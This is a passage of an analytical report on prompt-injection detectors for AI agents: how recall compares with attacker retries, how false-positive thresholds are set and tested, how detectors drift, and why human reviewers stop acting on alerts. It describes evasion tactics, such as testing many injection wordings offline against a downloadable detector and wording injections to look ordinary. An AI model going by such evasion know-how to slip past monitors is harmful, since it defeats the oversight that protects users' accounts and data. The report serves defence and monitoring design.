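Even a good detector misses some injections at a 1% FPR, and people disagree about how much a partial filter is worth. If attackers spread injections widely and don't react to the guardrail, a detector that catches 58% of them prevents 58% of the harm, provided the ones it misses are no more dangerous than the ones it catches. A partial filter can also be useful in a layered design, where no single layer has to be close to perfect. Liu treats detectors this way, as filters to combine with defences that keep untrusted data away from the part of the system that plans actions.

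The counterargument is that an attacker can try again. If a detector catches each attempt independently with probability $r$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets past it is

$$1-r^n$$

At 99% recall, the chance that at least one attack gets through reaches 50% after 69 attempts. At the 82.2% recall that Horizon-Labs achieved on AgentDojo, it takes only four. That difference hardly matters to an attacker who can send emails automatically. On this view, 99% recall is too low for a guardrail that protects a mailbox or a bank account, because one successful attack is enough to breach security.

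Both arguments can be expressed as the number of attempts an attacker needs. An injection succeeds only if it passes the detector and the model then follows it. If each attempt has the same chance of success, a detector with recall $r$ multiplies the average number of attempts needed by $1/(1-r)$, which is a factor of 100 at 99% recall, 5.6 at 82.2% and 2.4 at 58%. A factor of 5.6 may stop an attacker who has to get a new product listing past a marketplace's moderators for each attempt, but it won't stop one who uses a script to send attempts to a list of addresses.

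Real attempts aren't independent, which can help the attacker. A classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so an injection that passes once will keep passing until the company changes the detector or the threshold. Many of the detectors Liu tested are free to download. An attacker who knows which one a company uses can test thousands of wordings on their own computer and send only one that works, without setting off an alert.

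The expected-cost method also assumes that the number of attacks stays the same whatever the detector catches. That is reasonable for untargeted attacks. But if an attacker keeps trying until an injection works, extra recall only delays the successful attack, so the formula overstates the value of that recall. A company that faces both kinds of attack could accept partial recall for tasks where a successful injection does little damage, and require a person's approval before the agent sends money or files, so that it is still protected when the detector misses an attack.

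Each retry also gives the defender another chance to detect the attack. At 58% recall, an attacker who tries five times has a 99% chance of triggering at least one alert, assuming the attempts are independent. That alert is useful if someone investigates it quickly and blocks the sender, but at the example company, with a 1% FPR, the analyst would have to find it among about 10,000 false alarms from the same day.

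## How is a threshold set and checked on real traffic?

A company has to set its threshold before it sees the traffic the threshold will apply to. Suppose the example company has chosen a false-positive budget of 0.05% per output, which keeps false interruptions to about 1% of tasks. It needs a cutoff score that produces that rate on its own tool outputs, and some evidence that the rate will last.

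### Collecting, labelling and splitting

The harmless items should come from the deployment's own logs, because thresholds set on convenient text tend not to hold elsewhere. *Beyond AUROC* set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. The jailbreak detector MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of them, depending on which of four language models it guarded. Chance error from using only 200 prompts could explain a rate of up to about 9%. Setting the threshold on the same number of real users' prompts produced fewer false positives, so the kind of text mattered more than the amount.

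Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought MTK's FPR back to between 3.2% and 5.4% but lowered recall. On Llama 2, average recall over 12 attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The higher recall had depended on flagging 23.6% of harmless prompts.

Logged traffic contains some attacks, about three in every 30,000 outputs at the example company. If these attacks score highly and stay in the harmless set, they push the threshold up and lower recall. A 0.05% budget allows 15 flags in 30,000 outputs, so three attacks would use up a fifth of it. Only the highest scores affect the threshold, so analysts can prevent this by labeling the few hundred highest-scoring outputs instead of all 30,000.

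The labelling rule should be simple. In the blind check by Shire and Kim, two annotators almost always agreed on whether a prompt was harmless, but agreed only 75.5% of the time on whether it was also related to security.

The company then splits the items into a calibration set for choosing the threshold and a held-out set for testing it. Related items have to stay in the same set. Shire and Kim put every paraphrase of a prompt in the same split, and a company should do the same with copies of a web page, emails built from one template and outputs from one task. It's better to take the held-out set from later weeks than the calibration set, because randomly splitting traffic from the same period can't show that the traffic is changing.

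*From Detection to Decision*, an eBay study by Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), used separate data to choose prompts and to calibrate its detectors, then froze every setting before running 47,611 test examples. At the common default threshold of 0.5, the four detectors flagged between 4.8% and 14.3% of harmless examples and missed between 17% and 93% of attacks. The test set was deliberately difficult, but the results are another reason not to rely on a default threshold.

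### Picking the threshold from ranked scores

Suppose the limit is 1% and the calibration set has 1,000 harmless items. If the threshold is set at the 99th percentile of their scores, so that exactly ten items score above it, the false-positive rate on future traffic from the same source has about a 58% chance of exceeding 1%. The highest scores in the sample depend partly on chance, and if they happen to be low, the threshold will be too low.

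Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* with 1,000 simulated data sets and a 5% limit. Only about half of the resulting thresholds met the limit. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several subsets of the data, did no better.

Their correction asks how few calibration items the threshold may flag if the company wants to be, say, 95% sure of meeting the limit. If a threshold flags $m$ of $n$ harmless calibration items, the probability that its true FPR exceeds $\alpha$ is at most

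$$\sum_{j=0}^{m}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{n-j}$$

This is the chance of seeing $m$ or fewer false alarms in $n$ items if the true rate were exactly $\alpha$. The company picks the largest $m$ that keeps the sum at or below 5% and sets the threshold at the score ranked just below those $m$ items. The rule needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. For a 1% limit it gives:

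| Harmless calibration items | Flags at the 99th percentile | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% | Flags allowed after correction | Average FPR after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 65% | 0 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 58% | 4 | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 53% | 83 | 0.84% |

With a small sample, the company has to leave much of the budget unused to be confident of staying within it. For the 0.05% limit, a sample of 30,000 items allows eight flags instead of 15. With 6,000 items, the threshold has to sit at the highest harmless score in the sample, and with fewer than about 5,990, the method can't give 95% confidence.

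A threshold that leaves part of the false-positive budget unused can miss many attacks. In *Beyond AUROC*, MTK caught 11.4% of one family of attacks on Llama 2 at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. It is therefore worth collecting more harmless items, so that a company can measure its false-positive rate more precisely and set the threshold closer to its budget.

Many detectors give a large number of items the same top score. If more harmless items share that score than the false-positive budget allows, the only threshold that stays within the budget is one that flags nothing.

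Tong and colleagues assume that the items are independent and come from the same source as future traffic. Outputs from one task often resemble each other, so 30,000 outputs from 1,500 tasks contain less information than 30,000 unrelated ones. The company can measure the effect by repeatedly resampling whole tasks and checking how far the threshold moves.

### How many items the held-out test needs

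If the detector flags none of 3,000 harmless held-out items, its true FPR could still be 0.1%, because at that rate about 5% of such samples would contain no false positives. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends a simple version of this calculation to surgeons. If an event hasn't happened in $n$ cases, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about $3/n$. Showing that an FPR is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless items with no false positives.

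If the test does produce false positives, the same binomial formula gives an exact interval. For three false positives in 3,000, an observed rate of 0.1%, the 95% interval runs from 0.02% to 0.29%, so the true rate could be a fifth of the observed rate or almost triple it. The lower limit is the rate at which three or more false positives would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

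A company usually cares only about the upper limit, so it can put the whole 5% on that side. The table shows roughly how many harmless items it then needs.

| FPR limit to support at 95% confidence | If it sees no false positives | If it sees one | If it sees three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 770 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 7,800 |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 9,500 | 15,500 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 78,000 |
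| 0.003% | 100,000 | 158,000 | 258,000 |

These figures apply to a single test of one fixed threshold. If the company tries ten thresholds on the held-out set and keeps the one that looks best, the set has become calibration data, and the company needs a new held-out set.

### What temperature scaling can and can't fix

A score of 0.99 often doesn't mean a 99% chance of an attack. Temperature scaling is a standard correction that converts the score $p$ to log-odds $z$, divides by a constant $T$ and converts back:

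$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

Engineers fit $T$ on labelled examples. If $T = 2$, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. The scores are less extreme, but the first item still ranks above the second. Every threshold on the old scale has an equivalent on the new one that flags the same items, so the ROC curve doesn't change.

Lan and colleagues applied this to the larger version of Prompt Guard 2. Its log loss, a penalty for confident mistakes, fell from 5.06 to 1.10, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model missed 39,119 of 41,981 attacks, the same number as before.

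Scaling is still useful to a company that chooses its threshold by expected cost, because that method requires probabilities. It doesn't help a company that sets its threshold by rank, which would also have to convert the threshold to the new scale if the scores were rescaled.

### When the attacks and documents change

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested what happens when a company keeps the same threshold while its traffic changes. He set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 399 harmless standalone prompts, then applied it unchanged to other collections, including emails and tables with an instruction added at the end. The hijack attacks below told the model to change its output, for instance by encoding or translating it. The fourth detector was a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, used as a judge.

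| Detector | FPR on the original prompts | FPR on emails and tables | FPR on NotInject | Attacks missed, original prompts | Hijack attacks missed, emails and tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 1.0% | 39.7% | 46.0% | 54.8% | 69.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 1.0% | 14.5% | 19.2% | 53.2% | 69.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 1.0% | 2.7% | 13.0% | 83.7% | 96.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 1.0% | 0.1% | 2.9% | 31.2% | 80.5% |

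The FPR rose here because the harmless text changed along with the attacks. In a deployment, the attacks can change while the harmless text stays the same. A company may then stay within its false-positive budget for a year while recall collapses, and its alert counts would not show the drop.

The judge would probably catch some of the attacks it missed if its threshold were set on the company's own documents. It ranked most hijacked documents above harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.909, but the old threshold was too strict for documents and used only a tenth of the 1% false-positive budget. A new threshold would not fix ProtectAI v2, which had an AUC of 0.42 on the same test, worse than random ranking.

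The overall calibration error didn't reveal the problem either. Calibration error is the average gap between a detector's scores and the actual share of attacks among items with those scores. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 on documents with scams or misinformation, it was only 0.062, because 778 of the 838 documents were harmless and scored low. On the 60 attacks alone, it was 0.907. The average attack scored about 0.09, so a company can't treat a low score as proof that a document is safe.

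Biswas also reports that the detectors were, on average, at least 99% confident in their misses. This follows largely from his thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028 for the three classifiers. Any attack they missed had to have a score close to zero.

### Monitor-only mode, then enforcement in stages

A held-out set can miss something that happens every day in production, so the next step is to run the guardrail on all traffic in monitor-only mode. At a million outputs a day, the example company learns its overall flag rate within hours. The FPR can be at most slightly higher than this rate, because almost everything the company screens is harmless. The trial should still last at least a month, to include events such as payroll runs and month-end invoices.

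*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a small trial of this kind. The tool looked for errors that an agent system had turned into plausible but false text, rather than for injections. Its first production run revealed a systematic false positive. Wu fixed it, then ran a 26-day monitor-only trial that raised no further false alarms. Wu had written down the conditions for switching on enforcement before reading the trial's data, which makes it harder to argue afterwards that a disappointing result was good enough.

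Once enforcement began, the tool raised no alerts in 12 observed days. Wu reported its live precision as undefined, since there were no alerts to judge, and didn't count the silence as a success. That caution was justified because, at one point in development, the connection meant to enforce the tool's verdicts had silently failed. A company can rule this out by regularly sending a harmless test injection through the live guardrail and checking that it is flagged.

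Monitor-only mode can't show how agents and users react to a block. An agent may retry a blocked page, and a user may rephrase a request and set off another alarm. The company therefore needs to start enforcement on a small, random share of tasks and compare them with the rest.

At the example company, 1% of tasks is 500 a day, which produce 10,000 outputs. At an FPR of 0.05%, the guardrail should raise about five false alarms a day on those outputs. Suppose the company agrees in advance to pause if it sees more than ten in a day. If alarms are independent, a guardrail that meets its budget would trigger a pause on about 1% of days, while one with four times the permitted FPR would trigger a pause on 99% of days. If the trial goes well, the company can extend enforcement to 10% of tasks and then to all of them. It should also set an end date for monitor-only mode, or the trial may become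 permanent.

### What breaks a threshold after launch

New kinds of document are the most obvious danger. At a threshold of 0.5, Shire and Kim's DistilBERT detector flagged 0.16% of harmless medical texts and about 25% of harmless legal ones, although the legal figure varied widely between training runs. If the example company connected a contract archive that supplied 2% of its outputs, and a quarter of those were flagged, it would get 5,000 extra false alarms a day, ten times its whole budget of 500.

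A tool can also trigger false positives by reformatting harmless content. Shire and Kim took harmless security-related prompts and wrapped them in JSON (a common data format), padded them with other text or gave them an official-looking prefix. Their DeBERTa detector flagged 81% of the results, about twice its rate on the full set of unaltered prompts. Each language also needs its own test. Shire and Kim's benchmark is entirely in English, so a company can't use it to predict the false-positive rate when its Polish office starts using the agent.

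Updates to the detector are another risk. For each of their five DeBERTa training runs, Shire and Kim chose the threshold that maximised F1, and it ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The range was this wide because F1 was almost the same over many thresholds, so tiny differences decided which one came out best. The score scale itself seems to have been fairly stable, since at a fixed threshold of 0.5 the FPR on ordinary prompts stayed close to 1.2% in all five runs. Choosing the threshold by rank avoids this problem, but the company still has to choose it again after every retraining.

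Some detectors compare each prompt with a bank of reference examples, and changing the bank can matter as much as retraining. In *Beyond AUROC*, redrawing only MTK's reference examples made its recall for one attack family on Mistral vary from zero to 100%. When a vendor hosts the detector, the customer may not know that it has changed, so it's safer to request a fixed version than "latest". A new version of the agent can also change the FPR, because it may open different pages and call different tools.

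Checking whether any one department's false-positive rate has drifted takes far more data than checking the overall rate. To show that each of 20 departments is below 0.05%, the company would need about 6,000 harmless items from each, with no false positives. To be 95% confident in all 20 results together, it would need about 12,000 from each, or 240,000 in total. Small departments may never produce that many, so the company may have to pool similar ones or accept a looser limit for them.

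Daily flag counts are the easiest way to notice drift. On the invented curve, the 0.05% setting produces about 564 flags a day, 500 false and 64 true. If flags were independent, the count would rarely fall outside 490 to 640. Real counts vary more because flags cluster, so the company should take the normal range from its monitor-only period and track each tool separately. Someone has to read a sample of the alerts to find out whether a rise comes from an attack or a new document template. A sudden fall should also be investigated, because the guardrail may have stopped working.

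### Missed attacks leave no label

The company can measure false positives on live traffic with fairly little work because every one of them is among the flagged items. If analysts read 100 randomly chosen alerts from the day's 564 and find 89 false, about 500 of the day's alerts are false. Reading the sample takes a little over eight hours at five minutes per alert.

Complaints and appeals are a much worse source for counting false alarms, because users can't complain about text they never knew the guardrail had dropped, and many who notice a block will try again instead. Drug regulators have a similar problem with voluntary reports of side effects from patients and doctors. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against using such reports to estimate how common a side effect is. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment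 of safety signals* suggests multiplying reported cases by up to ten to test whether under-reporting would change a conclusion. If the example company received 25 complaints a day, multiplying by ten would give 250, only half of its daily false alarms. Complaints are still a good way to find which tool or team has a problem.

Recall is much harder to measure, because a missed attack looks the same in the logs as a harmless output. At 64% recall, 36 injections a day get through among nearly a million passed outputs. A random audit of 10,000 of those outputs would have a 70% chance of finding none. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 36 per million get through, the company would have to read about 83,000 outputs and find no injections. At ten seconds per output, that would take its analysts more than 25 days.

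An audit can find more missed attacks by concentrating on suspicious items, such as those that a different detector flags. The items just below the threshold may include few missed attacks. In Lan and colleagues' test, the attacks that the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed at a threshold of 0.5 scored 0.011 on average. Some of the audit therefore has to be random, with each attack found there weighted by the sampling rate. If the company reads one in every 100 items, for example, each attack it finds counts as 100.

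Planting attacks measures recall more precisely, but only for the kinds of attack planted. The company inserts known injections into copies of its own tool outputs and counts how many the guardrail catches. If it catches 160 of 200, estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 74% to 85%. The choice of attacks affects the result far more than this margin of error. In *Beyond AUROC*, MTK's recall on Llama 2 ranged from 3% to 96% across 12 attack families at one threshold, so a tester could get almost any average by changing the mix.

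The company should also check which planted attacks work on its own agent. Only about two in five of the document injections in Biswas's study succeeded against the two language models he tried, and those the detectors missed were about as likely to work as those they caught. Planted attacks measure recall only for attacks the testers thought of, so the company should record recall separately for each type of attack and add new types as they appear.

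## Why do people stop acting on alerts?

A guardrail can stay within its false-positive budget and still fail, because someone has to act on its alerts. Alert fatigue is the tendency of people who receive many alerts, most of them unimportant, to pay less attention and respond less often. It has at least four causes, and each calls for a different fix. Analysts may have more alerts than they have time to review. They may have learned that alerts are usually wrong. They may have answered the same prompt so often that they no longer read it. Or real attacks may be so rare that even a careful reader stops expecting them.

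Little research directly examines people who review injection alerts. Most of the evidence comes from hospital software, permission prompts in a coding agent, laboratory experiments with alarms, and security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks.

### More alerts than hours

At its current 1% FPR, the example company's guardrail raises 10,079 alerts a day, and the company's three analysts can read 108 of them. The other 9,971 join a backlog that reaches nearly 300,000 after a month. If the analysts read alerts in the order they arrive, they finish the first day's alerts in the fourth month.

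Suppose they read a random selection each day instead. The table uses the invented detector curve from the cost calculations.

| FPR | Alerts a day | Share the analysts can read | Attacks flagged | Attacks that someone reads about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 70 | 100% | 40 | 40 |
| 0.01% | 150 | 72% | 50 | 36 |
| 0.05% | 564 | 19% | 64 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 1,070 | 10% | 70 | 7 |
| 1% | 10,079 | 1% | 80 | fewer than 1 |

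Loosening the threshold doubles the number of attacks the detector flags but reduces the number that anyone sees to almost zero. This happens even if the analysts never get tired and believe every alert.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. The rate is 98.9% at the example company's current setting. The paper also defines a measure of how far analysts' accuracy falls during a shift. A company should track both, because hiring helps reduce the uninvestigated rate but may do little about the fall in accuracy.

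A team that can barely keep up is also vulnerable to a single bad day. At the 0.003% setting, the analysts have time for 38 more alerts a day than they get. If a new document template sets off 500 extra alerts, they finish that day 462 alerts behind and need another 12 days to catch up.

Real SOCs face similar volumes. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a 2024 paper by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed 115.6 million network alerts from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois. From late 2020 an automatic blocker handled 44.9% of alerts, which still left about 13,764 a day for a team of nine. If all nine had spent eight hours every day on alerts alone, they would have had about 19 seconds for each. The real workload was heavier because the data left out alerts from several other tools.

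A team of nine is not unusually small. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that the most common size for a fully staffed SOC is two to ten people, and that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock. Keeping one seat occupied for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, so a team of ten has about two people on duty at a time.

The Illinois records suggest that staffing affects when people notice attacks. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, but analysts discovered most attacks during the working day, most often between 8 and 10 a.m. They discovered the most on Mondays and the fewest on Sundays. In November 2021, an attacker got into a database server at night. The first alert came at 3:44 a.m., when the server began scanning other machines. More than 1,000 more alerts followed before an analyst recognised the attack and cut the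 server off at 7:11. Yang and colleagues don't attribute the delay to fatigue, and having few analysts on at night would be enough to explain it.

Analysts who can't read every alert have to decide which to skip. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who write blanket suppression rules, skim by severity or rely too heavily on the tool's severity scores. Reading the highest-scored alerts first is sensible if the scores are accurate. But an injection worded to look ordinary will get a low score, so it will sit near the bottom of the queue even if the detector flags it.

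### Learning that alerts are usually wrong

People who hear many false alarms learn to discount later alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of people working with imperfect automation, cites a 1983 work by Breznitz on this "cry-wolf effect". It also cites 1985 research by Sorkin and Woods, which found that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only if the alarm's false-positive rate is fairly low.

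Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured the effect in 138 undergraduates. The students worked on a demanding coordination task while alarms went off. Coloured lights and aircraft cockpit sounds signalled three levels of urgency. The share of true alarms was 25%, 50% or 75%. About 90% of the students responded roughly as often as the alarms were true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

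Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true and a student responds to a random quarter of them, the student makes the right choice 62.5% of the time:

$$0.25 \times 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.625$$

If 25% of alarms are true, ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time. Responding to every alarm would be right only 25% of the time, but it would catch all the true ones. People who match their response rate to the share of true alarms, and so respond to only a quarter of them, miss three quarters of the true ones.

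If the example company's analysts acted on the same share of alerts as are real, 0.8%, they would act on 80 of the day's 10,079 alerts, and on average fewer than one of those would be a real attack. This extrapolates far beyond the experiment, where the least reliable alarms were about 30 times as likely to be true and the participants were students doing a laboratory task. But it is hard to see why professionals with much less reliable alarms would respond more often than the students did.

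Ignoring alerts can also be the right decision. If a missed attack costs 100 times as much as reading an alert, the average alert at the example company isn't quite worth reading. An analyst who can't tell which alerts are more likely to be real attacks would then save the company money by closing them all unread. Telling that analyst to be more vigilant would waste time, because the problem is the alerts' low precision.

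*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found that hospital staff who received many false or useless alarms sometimes ignored them, including alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse. Of the 48 studies in the review that examined alerts, 30 reported negative effects, 14 positive ones and four a mixture. The count shows that the problem is common, but it doesn't measure how much less often staff respond after a given number of false alarms.

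Asking staff whether they feel fatigued may not reveal that they have stopped acting on alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, some participants reported less fatigue from alerts of little use. One explained that staff didn't rely on those alerts, so they didn't find them tiring. A security team that has given up on its guardrail might also report little fatigue.

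### Repeated reminders

The best-known figures on repetition come from *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), which studied 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. From January 2010 to June 2013, the centres' record system showed these clinicians about 1.27 million reminders, such as that a patient was due a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

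Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already received them for the same patient that year. Clinicians were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats.

The 30% figure comes from comparing clinicians who received different numbers of reminders, whatever the reminders were about. If the effect compounds, a clinician who gets three more reminders per visit than a colleague accepts them at about a third of the colleague's rate. The 10% figure measures the effect of seeing the same reminder again. If that effect also compounds, raising the share of repeats from 25% to 50% would lower acceptance by about 41%.

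Part of the 30% drop may be due to lack of time during the visit. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If clinicians had time to act on only a fixed number, going from 3.2 reminders to 4.2 would lower the acceptance rate by 24% even if their attention didn't decline. Ancker and colleagues found no effect from the number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year, but a yearly total is a poor measure of how rushed a particular visit was.

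Clinicians may also have good reasons to dismiss repeated alerts. If a clinician had overridden the first instance of a reminder, the chance of overriding later ones was 87.9%, compared with 51.9% if the clinician had accepted it. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. A doctor who has already decided that a warning doesn't apply to a patient doesn't need to think it through again. But the doctor may keep dismissing the warning from habit after the patient's circumstances have changed.

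Ancker and colleagues also tested whether people become desensitised to an alert over time, and found little sign of it. Of the six new reminders they followed, only one, for flu vaccines, showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But they also cite a randomised study by Embi and Leonard, in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Six reminders are too few to settle the question, so a company can't assume that analysts will respond to a guardrail in its second year as they did in its first month.

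Other clinical evidence on the number of alerts is mixed. An influential review that Ancker and colleagues cite found no relationship across studies between how many alerts clinicians received and what share they overrode. In a children's hospital, pharmacists overrode 93% of drug interaction alerts before the hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards, so the share they accepted doubled from 7% to 14%. Pharmacists may have paid more attention to the remaining alerts, but acceptance would also have doubled with no change in their behaviour if the hospital had removed half of its alerts and pharmacists had always overridden those. A company that removes some of its guardrail's alerts should therefore compare responses to the kinds of alert it kept, before and after the change, rather than overall acceptance rates.

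### When real attacks are rare

Rarity can lower detection even when an analyst has time to read every alert and has not grown used to the wording. Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people make uncertain judgements, shows why. Suppose each alert leaves the analyst with an impression of how suspicious it is. Impressions of harmless alerts follow a bell curve centred on 0, and impressions of real attacks follow a curve of the same width centred on $d'$, so a larger $d'$ means that the two are easier to tell apart. The analyst reports an alert if the impression exceeds a cut-off $c$. If $P$ is the share of alerts that are real, the cut-off with the lowest expected cost is

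$$c = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\left(\frac{1-P}{P} \times \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}\right)$$

Here $C_{FP}$ is the penalty for reporting a harmless alert and $C_{FN}$ is the penalty for dismissing a real one. If half of the alerts are real, an analyst with $d' = 2$ who treats both mistakes as equally bad has a best cut-off of 1 and catches 84% of attacks. At the example company's precision of 0.8%, the best cut-off rises to 3.4 and the analyst catches only 8%. The analyst is equally good at telling attacks from harmless text in both cases, but needs much stronger evidence to report an alert when so few are real.

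Even this analyst, using a cut-off of 3.4, would make about 77 mistakes in a day's 10,079 alerts, only slightly fewer than the 80 made by someone who dismissed them all. If missing an attack were 100 times as bad as reporting a harmless alert, the best cut-off would be 1.1. The analyst would then catch 81% of attacks, but would also report about 1,330 harmless alerts a day. An employer's incentives can therefore matter as much as an analyst's skill. If a manager complains about every unnecessary report and never hears about missed attacks, the analyst has good reason to use the higher cut-off.

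These figures illustrate a model and don't measure real analysts. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports a field study in which 12 SOC employees judged whether real alarms from their own centre signalled true security problems. They were right 83% of the time but could rarely give a correct justification. The study gives some idea of what analysts can do with their full attention, because a researcher was waiting for each answer. They would have less reason to think about every alarm halfway through a queue of 10,000. How good 83% is depends on the mix of alarms. In the example company's queue, an analyst could be right 99.2% of the time by calling every alert false.

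### Alerts that are correct but harmless

SOC analysts often complain about false positives, but they don't all mean the same thing by the term. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and then interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming, and four did not.

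The 99% in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measured rate. "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives," the analyst said, adding that the team still had to look at them. The figure refers to the share of alerts that are false, not the share of harmless activity that triggers an alert.

Several interviewees separated false alarms, where nothing relevant had happened, from what one called "benign triggers", where the tool finds exactly what its rule describes but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For example, many companies knowingly run outdated versions of Java, so a rule that looks for them fires constantly and correctly. Another analyst had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack.

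Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers. Their interviews only weakly support this, because the 99% estimate came from an analyst at one SOC and the claim that benign triggers are very common came mainly from an incident responder at another. Yang and colleagues later measured the share of benign triggers directly. With help from two analysts at the Illinois centre, they sorted 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

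| Cause | Share of alerts | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% | the break-in to the database server |
| Failed attempt | 27.4% | outsiders scanning the network or guessing passwords |
| Benign trigger | 48.9% | authorised tests by a security company |
| Unknown | 23.7% | no clear explanation |

The 0.01% overstates how visible successful attacks usually were, because 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts it represents came from one of the three attacks, the database break-in. The other two together produced 13 of the 14.4 million alerts.

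The automatic blocker removed the failed attempts that Yang and colleagues identified, along with some of the benign triggers. Of the alerts that still reached the analysts' queue, about 57% were benign triggers, or roughly 7,800 a day, and 43% were unknown. Even if every unknown alert was a detector's mistake and engineers fixed all of them, the benign triggers would remain.

The same limit applies to an injection guardrail. A supplier's website may tell AI assistants to quote its prices with tax included, and the company's own security team may plant test injections. Both are instructions aimed at a model, so flagging them is correct. If half of the example company's 9,999 false alerts were like this, a detector that made no mistakes would still raise about 5,080 alerts a day, and only 1.6% of them would be attacks. To remove the rest, someone has to supply information about the company,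 such as which tests are running and which suppliers' instructions are acceptable.

That information can be hard to find. The most persistent "attacker" in the Illinois data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the automatic blocker and hadn't documented. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about investigating a flood of unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool. The networking team sat next to the analysts, but nobody had mentioned the tool.

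Benign triggers may also explain why researchers disagree about how much false positives bother analysts. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff worried about the volume of alerts but didn't consider false positives a major problem. An analyst who considers an alert about old Java correct but useless could easily answer that way. The alert still takes time to check, whether or not the analyst calls it a false positive.

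Industry surveys mostly point to false positives as a serious burden. Lemon (2025) calls them "the leading operational burden" in *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey*. Stamus Networks, a security vendor that helped sponsor the survey, reports that 73% of organisations named them as their top detection challenge. But security leaders asked about the whole SOC may have other priorities. Security MEA's *24% of Cyber Leaders Cite Visibility Gaps as Top SOC Challenge*, reporting on the 2026 SANS survey, ranks a lack of visibility across the organisation ahead of staffing and automation gaps. Surveys like these can show what people find frustrating, but not whether frustrated analysts miss more attacks.

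Some security operations centers (SOCs) judge their analysts by how many tickets they close, which rewards quick dismissals. At SOCs that monitor other companies' networks, Alahmadi and colleagues heard that analysts pass doubtful alerts to the customer because they fear missing something, so the customer has to deal with the false positives. Analysts also lose respect for tools that don't explain why an alert fired, because they have to work out the reason themselves before they can judge the alert.

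In the 2013 breach of the retailer Target, a newly installed tool detected the attackers' malware, and the company's team in Bangalore passed the alert to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest only that the security team might have been sceptical of the tool, though people often cite the case as an example of alert fatigue. The team could also have been short of time or have misjudged this alert.

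Reviews of the research don't yet give a firmer answer. Ndichu and colleagues examined 87 core studies of AI tools for screening security alerts and found that few had evidence from real operations. They discuss an earlier review by Tariq and colleagues, published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025, which organises the field by whether AI automates analysts' work, assists with it or shares it. Both reviews are more useful as guides to possible tools than as evidence of why analysts stop responding.

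### A dangerous command among safe ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the experiment that most closely resembles a person supervising an AI agent. When a developer reviews actions manually, Claude Code shows a permission prompt before it runs a command. Unlike guardrail alerts, these prompts appear for routine commands as well as suspicious ones, but in both cases someone has to find a rare dangerous item among many harmless ones.

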